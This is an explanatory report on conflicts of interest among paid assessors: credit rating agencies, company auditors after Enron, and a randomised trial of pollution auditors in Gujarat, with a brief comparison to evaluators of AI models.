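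Assessor shopping was also easy, because banks could run the agencies' software themselves before asking for a rating and could get preliminary reviews without paying. Investors could have allowed for shopping if they had known how many agencies an issuer had approached, but issuers didn't have to tell them.

If a security has only one rating, its issuer may have shopped for it by turning down lower ratings from other agencies. Benmelech and Dlugosz studied 30,499 tranches and found that those with a single rating were 6 percentage points more likely to have been downgraded by January 2008 than those with three. Among AAA tranches, those with one rating were almost 14 points more likely to have been downgraded than those with two. But only 6% of the tranches had a single rating, and 84% had two or three. Benmelech and Dlugosz concluded that ratings shopping may have contributed, but that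 it was unclear whether it led to the collapse.

With data covering more of the crash, Griffin and colleagues found the opposite pattern for CDOs. AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. This is hard to explain if the agencies were honest and only the issuers were selective, but makes more sense if the stricter agency often lowered its standard to avoid losing the deal. If so, the threat that issuers would shop for ratings may have done more damage than the shopping itself.

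### What the models left out

Favours to issuers and ratings shopping can't account for most of the AAA securities. If the agency that Griffin and Tang studied had followed its model exactly, it would still have given AAA ratings to 43% of the average deal in the strictest group and 85% in the most generous one. Much of the problem lay in the models and their input data. Moody's didn't ask for borrowers' debt-to-income ratios, a standard measure of mortgage risk, until 2007.

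Still, a mistake in a model may not be innocent, because a lenient one attracts clients and leaves the agency with little commercial reason to look for it. S&P's model for CDOs of corporate debt assumed that defaults in different industries were uncorrelated, which analysts at the bank Wachovia called "outdated and implausible". The assumption also brought in business, because it let a bank get an AAA rating with a thinner cushion of lower tranches. When S&P tightened its criteria in December 2005, it put tranches from 18 deals under review, and 14 of those deals had no rating from any other agency.

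Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, puts more weight on incompetence. Banks almost entirely stopped issuing subprime securities after mid-2007, so S&P had no new fees to win in that market and needed to repair its reputation. It kept its ratings too high anyway. In April 2008, analysts at the bank UBS listed 292 subprime bonds that they expected to default at least in part. S&P still rated a third of them investment grade and 24 of them AAA. Lucas was himself an analyst at UBS, but the UBS forecasts he compares S&P's ratings with turned out to be, if anything, too optimistic. He argues that issuer-pays had let S&P prosper for decades without doing good credit analysis, and that S&P eventually lost the ability to do it.

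This is good evidence that removing a bad incentive doesn't immediately produce good work, but weaker evidence that incentives no longer mattered. S&P may have hesitated to admit mistakes while it faced the threat of lawsuits, and it still had other clients to keep. Lucas considers a boycott by those clients implausible because many investors insisted on S&P ratings.

### When S&P changed who paid

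The 1970s offer a cleaner test of whether it matters who pays for a rating. Between 1970 and 1974, issuers paid Moody's while investors paid S&P, and both agencies rated many of the same bonds. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares their ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. At first, S&P rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. After S&P began charging issuers in July 1974, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Because the paper measures S&P's ratings against Moody's ratings of the same bonds, a general change in the economy can't easily explain the rise.

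S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, which saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds whose issuers were likely to pay higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

A rise in ratings isn't necessarily inflation, though, since S&P's earlier grades may have been too harsh. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely in predicting default, relative to agencies paid by investors. Perhaps the new fees paid for better analysis, or issuers shared more information with an agency they had hired. The two findings are compatible, because an agency can learn more about its clients and still favour them. The higher ratings went to the bonds with most at stake, which suggests that S&P favoured its clients.

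A more recent study, *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* (Baghai and Becker, 2015), found that rating agencies in India gave higher ratings to companies that also bought consulting or other services from them, although those companies defaulted more often than others with the same rating.

### Why corporate bonds fared better

Issuer-pays does not always lead to disaster, since issuers paid for corporate bond ratings long before 2007 without those ratings collapsing. One reason is that corporate bonds come from thousands of companies, few of which matter much to an agency's income. But a handful of large banks brought most of the mortgage deals, and each could take away a great deal of business. By 2006 Moody's earned 44% of its revenue from structured securities and 32% from corporate bonds. According to the model by Mathis and colleagues, reputation stops restraining an agency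 in this situation.

Mistakes in company ratings are also easier to see. Companies publish accounts, share analysts follow them, and they fail one at a time in good years and bad, so evidence of an agency's accuracy builds up steadily. If an agency ignores the chance of a nationwide fall in house prices, its mortgage ratings look accurate every year until prices fall, and then they all fail together. In the earlier inequality, V was low and p was high for corporate bonds, and the reverse was true for mortgage securities.

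### Rules that make buyers want high ratings

The reputation argument holds only if buyers want accurate ratings, and regulation gave many of them a reason to want high ones instead. US bank regulators began to refer to ratings in the 1930s, and rules for insurers, brokers, pension funds and money market funds followed. From November 2001, a US bank needed $4 of its own capital for every $100 of mortgages it held, but only $1.60 for every $100 of mortgage securities rated AA or better. A bank could therefore turn its mortgages into securities, buy similar ones from other banks and hold less than half the capital against much the same risk.

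US insurers also face higher capital charges on lower-rated bonds. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, lists the charges in force at the time as $0.40 for every $100 of bonds rated A- or better, $1.30 for those in the BBB range and $4.60 for those in the BB range. For an insurer with $100 million of bonds rated BBB-, a one-notch downgrade would raise the charge by $3.3 million.

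A buyer whose regulator relies on credit ratings gains from a lenient rating as long as the bond doesn't default soon, and would rather the agency not correct its mistakes. The agency therefore loses fewer customers when it is wrong. A senior Moody's executive told US regulators as early as 1995 that issuers were no longer buying credibility with investors but "a license from a government". Rules that rely on ratings don't make inflated ratings inevitable, but they give buyers, the one group that would otherwise punish inflation, less reason to do so.

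The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 removed ratings from US federal financial regulation. State insurance regulators have also stopped using ratings to set capital requirements for mortgage securities, but still rely on them for many other assets.

### Would more competition or different fees help?

Competition may not improve ratings when issuers pay for them, because an agency can win an issuer's business by offering a higher grade. Becker and Milbourn, in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that as Fitch gained market share in corporate bonds, ratings from Moody's and S&P rose and became less informative. Bae, Kang and Wang disputed this in 2015, arguing that Fitch had a larger share in industries that also differed in other ways. After accounting for those differences, they found no evidence that competition inflated ratings.

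Structured securities give less reason for optimism. In 2006, Congress made it easier for new rating agencies to enter the market. Lucas cites a Wall Street Journal analysis of 30,000 ratings, which found that the newcomers tended to grade the same securities higher than the big three did. He suggests that agencies without a track record had nothing else to offer issuers.

In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, tried to discourage ratings shopping. He got the three big agencies to charge banks for preliminary reviews of mortgage securities, whether or not the bank went on to hire them. But banks could still choose which agencies to ask, and according to Lucas, they don't request reviews from agencies they know to be strict.

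Pagano and Volpin would have agencies go back to charging investors. Efing and Hau cite some supporting evidence, a comparison in which Rapid Ratings, an agency paid by subscribers, was quicker and more accurate than Moody's. But an agency that doesn't depend on issuers still depends on its customers, and investors who face rating-based rules have their own reasons to want high grades. Fazeli examined Egan-Jones, a US agency paid by investors, between 2013 and 2015. Among otherwise similar bonds, it gave better ratings to those with higher yields, especially near the boundary of investment grade. Higher yields normally indicate greater risk, and Moody's showed no such pattern. An insurer would welcome a high-yield bond that the rules treat as safe. However, Egan-Jones may have sincerely thought the market was too pessimistic about these bonds, and comparing ratings with yields can't rule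 that out.

Lucas instead proposes forbidding an agency to earn more from issuers than from selling credit research to investors. Agencies currently earn about 20 times as much from issuers, so they would have to produce research that investors wanted to buy or give up most of their income. The rule would reward skill as well as remove the temptation to favor issuers, although the buyers of the research could include the same regulated investors who prefer high ratings.

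### The Franken amendment

In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken that would have stopped issuers from choosing which agency gave a structured security its first rating. A board with a majority of members from the investment industry would have chosen the agency instead, by lottery or any other method that ignored the issuer's preference. The board would also have evaluated the agencies' performance every year. The issuer would still have paid for the rating and could have bought more from agencies it preferred, but investors would have had one rating from an agency the issuer hadn't picked.

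The amendment was dropped in negotiations with the House of Representatives. The final law required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, to study the idea and then adopt it or a better alternative. Opponents argued that investors would mistake an assigned rating for a government endorsement, and that agencies with guaranteed work would stop trying to improve. The SEC's staff reported in December 2012 and recommended only a round-table discussion. The SEC held one in 2013 and never created the board.

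Lucas also worries about guaranteed work, and expects agencies with fixed fees and random assignments to cut costs instead of improving their analysis. This is a serious objection to assigning work purely by lottery, which economists have tested with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. The objection is weaker against a board that gives more work to agencies with better records. But such a board would face a harder problem, because agencies would need decades to build a record of predicting rare, simultaneous defaults.

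### After the settlements

S&P settled a US government lawsuit over its pre-crisis ratings for about $1.5 billion in 2015, and Moody's later settled too. Both agencies renewed their commitments to impartial ratings. In *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, Herpfer and Maturana tested whether the agencies' behaviour changed, using corporate loans whose interest rate rises when the borrower's rating falls. One such loan, for $2.25 billion, cost the Walt Disney Company the same at A+ as at A, but a downgrade from A to A- would have cost it up to $225,000 a year. Under such a contract, whether a one-notch downgrade costs the agency's client money depends on the client's starting rating.

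The agencies were 26% less likely to downgrade a borrower in a given quarter when the cost of a downgrade to the borrower was one standard deviation higher, and they took longer when they did downgrade. The effect was stronger for their most profitable clients. It persisted when a crash in commodity prices made the borrowers' troubles obvious, so companies hiding bad news can't be the whole explanation. Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that it weakened after the settlements. The banks that made these loans charged somewhat more for them, then tended to sell them to funds that took less account of the problem. Even in the corporate market, then, having many clients and visible defaults reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it.

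Since 2025 the concern has shifted to private credit, meaning loans from investment funds and other lenders outside the public bond market. US life insurers have bought large amounts of it, often with private ratings that the agency shows only to the borrower and selected investors. In November 2025 Colm Kelleher, the chairman of UBS, warned that insurers were shopping for ratings among small agencies, much as banks had done before 2008. When analysts for the US state insurance regulators graded a sample of privately rated securities, their grades were on average almost three notches lower than the private ratings. Insurers still need less capital for highly rated securities, and outsiders can't compare a private rating with a rival agency's opinion or easily find out later whether it was right.

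## Company auditors before and after Enron

Company auditors, like rating agencies, are paid by the businesses they assess. After a series of accounting scandals around 2001, the United States kept that arrangement but restricted the other services auditors could sell to their clients and set up a public body to inspect audits.

### What an audit certifies

US law requires companies with publicly traded shares to hire and pay an independent auditor. The company prepares its financial statements, and the auditor gives an opinion on whether they fairly present its financial position under generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), the US accounting rules. The great majority of opinions are "clean". An auditor can also qualify its opinion, reject the statements or decline to give an opinion.

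A clean opinion covers less than many investors assume. The auditor tests a sample of transactions and accounting estimates. A company can also describe its finances accurately and still go bankrupt a few months later. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) describes an "expectations gap" between what readers take a clean opinion to mean and the sudden failures that sometimes follow one. It also argues that independence is the only justification for outside audits, since internal auditors could otherwise do the same job.

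### The fall of Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated its profits. Moore and colleagues put the correction at $650 million. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, one of the five firms that audited most large companies. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work.

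As regulators began to investigate Enron in autumn 2001, Andersen's staff shredded large numbers of documents about the company. Prosecutors indicted Andersen in March 2002, a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in June, and by the end of August it had stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in May 2005, because the judge's instructions had allowed the jury to convict without finding that Andersen knew it was doing wrong. By then almost nothing remained of the firm, which had once employed about 85,000 people.

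Andersen's collapse shows that an auditor can lose everything, and the fear of such a loss should have kept it honest. Enron's $52 million in fees was less than 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9.3 billion. With the invented probabilities used earlier, an assessor needs more than ten equal clients for honesty to be more profitable, and Andersen's revenue equaled the fees of nearly 180 clients the size of Enron. But the Houston partner in charge of the audit depended heavily on Enron, while partners all over the world would share the cost of a scandal. Andersen's head office didn't correct for this. When Carl Bass, a member of its own standards group, objected to some of Enron's accounting, Andersen took him off the account after Enron complained.

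Andersen had also kept most of its clients after an earlier scandal. The rubbish collection company Waste Management overstated its earnings by $1.43 billion over five years, and Moore and colleagues report that US regulators found Andersen had conspired to hide the true figures. In 2002 clients had a further reason to leave, because an auditor under indictment might not be able to sign their next accounts. It is therefore hard to say how much of Andersen's collapse was due to lost reputation and how much to the criminal case.

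Arthur Andersen's collapse may have made the remaining large audit firms harder to punish. In 2005 prosecutors let KPMG, which had sold illegal tax shelters, avoid a trial by paying $456 million. A conviction could have reduced the four large firms to three.

### The rules of 2002

Regulators had seen part of the problem before Enron failed. In June 2000 the SEC proposed banning auditors from selling several kinds of consulting to the companies they audited. The large accounting firms lobbied against the plan and sharply increased their political donations, and members of Congress pressed the SEC to weaken it. The SEC agreed to a compromise that let auditors keep selling these services but required companies to disclose what they paid for them. So months before the bankruptcy, Enron's shareholders could read that Andersen earned more from other work than from the audit.

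Congress went further in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Five of its provisions act on different parts of the auditor's conflict of interest.

| Provision | What it requires | Pressure it reduces | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on other services | An auditor may not sell an audit client bookkeeping, financial systems design, internal auditing and several other services | The client has less business to take away (V falls) | Tax work, if the client's audit committee approves |
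| Partner rotation | The lead partner must leave the account after five years | One person's ties to the client | The firm itself can stay indefinitely |
| Hiring by an audit committee | Independent directors appoint, pay and oversee the auditor | Managers can't easily dismiss an auditor for an adverse finding (q falls) | The directors still belong to the audited company |
| Cooling-off period | A firm may not audit a company whose top finance executives were on its audit team within the past year | The promise of a job (part of B) | Less senior jobs, and later ones |
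| Public inspection | The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) re-examines parts of selected audits and can impose penalties | A bad audit is more likely to come to light and costs more when it does (p and L rise) | Audits that inspectors don't select |

Moore and colleagues dismissed the independence rules as changes more in appearance than in fact. That seems fair for rotating lead partners, since the new partner still works for a firm that wants to keep the client. The audit committee is a more serious change, though directors may also prefer good news about a company they oversee.

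The PCAOB replaced a system in which accounting firms reviewed one another. It inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Inspectors read the auditor's working papers and interview the audit team. They choose some audits based on risk and others at random, and the firm has no say in the choice.

### Did the rules improve audits?

The evidence on whether consulting fees compromise auditors is mixed. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found more signs of manipulated profits at companies that bought relatively more non-audit services from their auditors. But *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found that auditors with large consulting fees were no less willing to warn that a struggling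 client might fail. Both studies use fees from before the ban, so neither tests its effect. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* judged that the ban seemed to be working, but did not compare the results with what would have happened without it.

After a rotation, the new partner needs time to learn the client's business. Rotation may still help by guaranteeing that someone else will soon see the work. *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) found that Chinese auditors made more corrections to clients' accounts in a partner's last year before compulsory rotation, and again in the successor's first year.

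The evidence for inspection is stronger because there is a natural comparison group. The PCAOB is supposed to inspect every auditor of a US-listed company, wherever the auditor works, but some foreign governments did not let it in. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016) compares auditors in those countries with foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect. The two groups did similar work before inspections began. Afterwards, auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive and reported more serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. The benefit appeared even in countries that had their own audit regulator.

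More warnings don't prove better judgement, since an auditor who fears inspectors may just become more cautious. But inspection also seems to have improved work that the PCAOB had no authority over. *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality* (Fung, Raman and Zhu, 2017) examined the same kind of foreign auditor, but looked at clients that were not listed in the United States, across 55 countries. Audits of these companies improved after the auditor's first inspection, beyond any effect of knowing that an inspection might come. This suggests that auditors changed their general practice, not just the audits that inspectors were likely to check.

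Investors also seem to have put more trust in company accounts. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2019) measured how far share prices moved in the three days around an earnings announcement, relative to how much the earnings differed from analysts' forecasts. Prices should move more if investors believe the figures. After inspections began, the response grew by almost 20% compared with foreign companies whose auditors were not yet subject to inspection. An earnings surprise that used to move a share price by 5% would then move it by nearly 6%.

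Many other things changed after Enron, so Gipper and colleagues also studied small auditors, because the PCAOB spread their first inspections over three years. Investors' responses again rose as the PCAOB phased in the inspections. Two of the three economists had held advisory or research posts at the PCAOB, but it did not fund the study. The study measured what investors believed about audits, and those beliefs could be wrong.

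### Reading the inspection results

The PCAOB reports a deficiency when an auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The table combines figures from the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) with newer ones from Jha (2026), *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*.

| Auditors | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 46% | 38% | 23% |
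| The four largest US firms | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| The six largest US firms in global networks | 34% | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms with more than 100 public clients | 53% | 52% | 18% |

These shares cover only the audits that inspectors chose, often because they looked risky, so the share among all audits is probably lower. An unsupported opinion can also be correct. An industry body's guide, the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, says that only one of 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led to a correction of the company's accounts. This is somewhat reassuring, but a company corrects its accounts only if someone finds the error, and an auditor who gathered too little evidence is less likely to find it.

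The improvement in 2025 is hard to interpret. Auditors may have done better work. The PCAOB believed they had in 2024, and credited more training, closer supervision and more time together in the office. Inspectors may also have chosen easier audits or become less strict. A fall from 52% to 18% in a single year seems large for better auditing alone. The PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, said in a statement carried by Jha's publication that staff were still trying to identify the causes.

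Auditors can also improve their inspection results by cheating. From 2015, KPMG, which was doing badly in inspections, obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to examine. One former PCAOB employee brought such information when joining KPMG, and others still at the PCAOB supplied more. KPMG staff then reworked some of the files before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 the firm paid $50 million to settle an SEC case over the leak and over cheating in staff training exams. According to prosecutors, one of the PCAOB employees who leaked the lists was hoping for a job at KPMG. Inspectors can have conflicts of interest too, and checking an assessor's work is much less useful if the assessor knows in advance which parts will be checked.

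### The PCAOB in 2026

The SEC approved the PCAOB's budget despite a proposal in Congress to eliminate the board, according to Cornerstone Research's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*. The PCAOB completed 37 enforcement actions in 2025, 27% fewer than the year before and the lowest number since 2021.

In June 2026, Logothetis set out a revision of the PCAOB's inspection programme (Cohn (2026), *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). The board also proposed dropping a 2024 requirement that the largest auditors hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). By August it planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn (2026), *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). But in November it created five specialist enforcement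 units to strengthen its investigations, according to Prickett (2026), *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*.

Moore and colleagues expected the pressure on auditors to fade. They describe a cycle in which an industry wins favourable rules, goes too far and causes visible losses, faces a public backlash, and regains its influence once the anger passes. Some recent changes fit this pattern, although a government that favours deregulation might have made them without any lobbying by auditors.

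### Bias without dishonesty

In Moore and colleagues' account of "moral seduction", pressure to favour the client builds up gradually, and most professionals never notice its effect on their conclusions. They think this, rather than a knowing decision to hide the truth, explains most bad audits.

A hypothetical company shows how this could happen. It sells $100 million of goods every year but wants to report growth of $1 million a year. In the first year it counts $1 million of the next year's sales early, which the auditor accepts as a borderline case. That leaves $99 million for the second year, so to report $102 million the company has to count $3 million of the third year's sales early. To report $103 million in the third year, it has to take $6 million from the fourth. Each request resembles one the auditor has already approved. To refuse the $6 million, the auditor would also have to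 admit that the earlier decisions were wrong.

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether people can set a client's interests aside when they try. In one experiment, 112 people worked in groups of four, with a buyer and a seller of a fictional company and an agent for each. After advising their clients, the agents privately estimated what the company was worth. They earned an extra $3 if they came within $3 million of an expert panel's valuation of $14 million, so they had no reason to exaggerate. The sellers' agents still estimated $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents $9.8 million.

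The agents knew that their role had influenced them but greatly underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by about $130,000 on average, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the experts'. The form of payment made no significant difference. Agents on a fixed fee were biased, as were those who stood to gain from the sale price or from future business.

A second experiment with another 112 people paid every agent a fixed fee and varied how well the agents knew their clients. The private estimates again differed, at $16.5 million for sellers' agents and $11.3 million for buyers' agents. The bias was no stronger among agents who had spent a few minutes getting to know their clients. When offered a bet, 57% of agents wagered that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the experts' estimates, but only 25% were.

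The researchers also gave 139 professional auditors five accounting problems with no clear answer under GAAP. Some auditors read that the company had hired them, and others read that they worked for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others.

If bias works this way, heavier penalties have a limited effect. A longer prison sentence raises L, but an auditor who sincerely believes the accounts are sound doesn't think they are committing a crime. Moore and colleagues add that punishment is distant and unlikely, while the client's displeasure is immediate. Auditors also know the managers personally but not the investors who rely on the audit. A code of ethics has the same weakness as penalties, because auditors who believe their own opinions think they are already following it. Penalties may still influence the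 firm, which can respond by having a second partner with no ties to the client review difficult decisions.

The experiments are less conclusive than the theory. The eight-point difference among auditors was small, and it was not statistically significant when they chose their own valuations. All of the auditors had recently come from Andersen and had signed a consent form entitled "Auditor independence and bias", which may have made them more careful than usual. If so, the study understates the bias. The other participants were mostly young people from around two universities, with no professional training or reviewer to satisfy, and $3 may not have been enough to make them try very hard. Each experiment had only 56 agents, so finding no effect of payment is weak evidence that payment doesn't matter, and the comparison of S&P's ratings before and after it began charging issuers suggests that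 it can matter.

### What AI assessors lack

The auditors in the experiment faced problems chosen because the accounting rules did not settle them. In ordinary audits, the rules settle many questions before anyone's loyalties can affect the answer, and an inspector can point to the rule that an auditor broke. AI assessors have few such rules. The idea of a regular audit in several new AI laws comes from finance. Accountants have spent decades working out when a company may record a sale, but nobody has an equally settled test of when a model is safe to release.

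Financial auditors also have legal backing when they ask for records. British law gives them access to a company's books at all times and lets them demand explanations from its staff. In the United States, executives may not mislead an auditor, and a company that withholds important records risks losing the clean opinion it needs to keep its shares listed. An AI evaluator usually sees what the developer has agreed to show. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers grant any further access an evaluator requests unless they have a specific reason to refuse, and that they explain each refusal. It proposes negotiating these terms in advance.

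An auditor may also have to pay for its mistakes. If a US company sells shares to the public using audited accounts that are materially false, buyers can sue the auditor, which has to show that it investigated properly. People harmed by an AI model have no comparable statutory claim against the evaluator that tested it, and even if they had one, a small non-profit evaluator could not pay much.

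## A randomised trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat

Most studies of brokers, raters and company auditors compare assessors that differed in more than who paid them. In 2009, four economists and the environmental regulator of Gujarat, a state in western India, began an experiment that avoids much of this problem. They randomly chose about half of a group of industrial plants, changed how those plants got their pollution audits, and had the pollution measured a second time to check whether the auditors had reported it accurately. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report the results in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

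### How plants bought their audits

Gujarat had required pollution audits since 1996. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), the High Court ordered yearly audits on top of government inspections after farmers sued the state over industrial waste in an irrigation canal. Each plant chose and paid a private audit firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the plant's air and water pollution, and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

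The board recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify a firm for a false report, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At such prices, many auditors can't have taken all the required measurements. The board thought the reports too unreliable to use and hardly reviewed them. Industry then unsuccessfully asked the High Court to scrap the audits on the grounds that the board wasn't following up on them.

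### Four changes at once

The trial covered all 473 plants that needed a private audit in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. About nine in ten made textiles. The researchers moved 233 plants to a reformed audit system for two years and left the other 240 under the existing one.

In the reformed system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it. They paid every auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the cost of the work and a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges also repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. These back-checks came without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.

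The fourth change, a bonus for accuracy, came in the second year. For each pollutant, the researchers divided the difference between the auditor's reading and the back-check by the standard deviation of the back-checks, so that they could average across pollutants. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed at 45,000.

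Duflo and colleagues argue that each measure depended on the others. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have remained valuable despite the back-checks. Without back-checks, auditors could have taken the higher fee and kept inventing numbers, or plants could have bribed them. In the earlier inequality, random assignment brings q close to zero and back-checks raise p. The higher fee raises L, because an auditor has more to lose if it is dropped from a well-paid scheme.

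If each plant has an independent 20% chance of a back-check, an auditor who invents the readings at ten plants has an 89% chance of having at least one of them checked. Pollution varies from day to day, so a single mismatch is weak evidence of false reporting, but a series of readings that are all too low is hard to explain by that variation.

### Readings just below the limit

The researchers also needed true readings from the control plants to compare the two systems, so late in the second year they had the same colleges back-check a sample of those plants. The control auditors had not been told to expect this, and the results did not affect their pay.

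The clearest sign of fraud was in the figures for suspended particles, an air pollutant with a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Control auditors reported that 93% of plants complied, and put 73% of plants in the narrow band between 75% and 100% of the limit. In the back-checks, only 19% fell in that band and 59% were over the limit.

Bunching alone doesn't prove that anyone lied, because plants may clean up just enough to comply in order to save money, or regulators may have set the limit at a level that most plants already met. But in either case the back-checks would have bunched in the same place, and they didn't. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor who never took a measurement couldn't have known that a plant was well within the limit, and a figure slightly below it was safe to report.

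The table gives the results of the comparison from late in the second year. The first three rows cover all pollutants and come from the paper's regressions, so their figures for the reformed system are approximate.

| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
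| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

The reform therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance, but auditors in the reformed system still recorded suspiciously many particle readings just below the limit.

Reported pollution levels rose as well. Control auditors' readings were on average 0.30 standard deviations below the back-checks, and the reform narrowed that gap by about 0.21 standard deviations. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and over the two years their reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new one. Duflo and colleagues estimated that the same firms' reports of biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, differed by about 27 milligrams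 per litre between the two systems, compared with a legal limit of 30.

Auditors announced their visits but back-checkers did not, so some control plants may have run their filters only on the day of the audit. The auditor's low reading would then have been accurate. This could account for part of the 29-point gap, but it wouldn't explain why so many readings fell in one narrow band. Plants in the reformed system also knew when the auditor was coming, so advance notice can't easily explain the difference between the groups.

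### Why emissions fell

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured emissions at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. The fall was mostly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network that ran the study, reports a 28% reduction for air and water pollutants combined, which does not show this difference.

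Nobody had tightened the limits or raised the fines, but the board already punished plants it knew to be heavy polluters. In the year before the trial, about 10% of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once. When inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the power less than 10% of the time. For readings over ten times the limit, it did so more than 70% of the time. An honest audit was therefore a much more serious threat to the dirtiest plants than to those slightly over the limit.

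The plants responded accordingly, with almost the entire fall in pollution coming from the worst fifth or so. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three points, which could be due to chance. The average fall also depends on a few control plants with extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank from 0.21 standard deviations to 0.11. They give good reasons to think the extreme readings were real, including those plants' records of past violations.

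If the board had ignored the audits, as it mostly had before, the auditors might have become more honest without the air or water getting any cleaner. Duflo and colleagues estimate the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of lower pollution at $7,300, but they call these numbers "far from definitive".

### Which change mattered?

The trial tested the changes as a package because 473 plants were too few to test each one separately. It can show that the package worked, but not whether random assignment alone would have been enough.

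The bonus was introduced later than the other reforms, so there is some evidence of its separate effect. At the start of the second year, pollution readings in the reformed group rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group. The bonus is a plausible cause, but other things changed at the same time. The researchers had just shown auditors how accurate their first-year readings were. They had also drawn a new set of auditors, and the number of audit firms in the reformed system rose from 18 to 27. Back-checks may also have worked on their own. When the colleges began checking control plants, audit firms that had recently been checked at one control plant reported more accurately at their others.

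The results for audit firms that worked under both systems rule out the explanation that the reform simply attracted better auditors. They also make it unlikely that extra income made auditors more careful, since that should have improved their work under both systems. The trial is less informative about the unconscious bias that Moore and colleagues describe, because inventing a reading for a sample that nobody took may be easier to deter than an honest but slanted judgement.

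The regulator's help was also unusual. Hardik Shah, a senior official at the board, was one of the study's principal investigators and made sure the reform ran as planned, according to 3ie, which helped fund the trial. Two years may have been too short for auditors and back-checkers to start colluding, a danger that Duflo and colleagues mention.

Pollution is also easy to check. The auditor and the back-checker took the same kind of sample at the same place with the same equipment, and the law set a number to compare the results with. Sampling and laboratory work for a whole year's audit cost about $400. Few other assessors report anything that an outsider can remeasure so cheaply. Duflo and colleagues also think that an auditor who needs a long time to learn a client's business, as a financial auditor does, should keep an assigned client for several years.

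### What Gujarat kept

The board's leaders approved the reform in 2012, but it needed the High Court's consent and began only in January 2015. Since then, software has assigned auditors to plants at random across the state, and J-PAL reports that plants pay a fixed price for the audit. A notice in Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders On Allotment* (2020) shows that random assignment was still in use that year.

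The board left out the back-checks. As of 2019, its officials read the audit reports but did not send anyone to repeat the measurements. One former official told 3ie that the board had adopted only the suggestions that were "practicable". 3ie suggests that the real obstacle may have been a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors.

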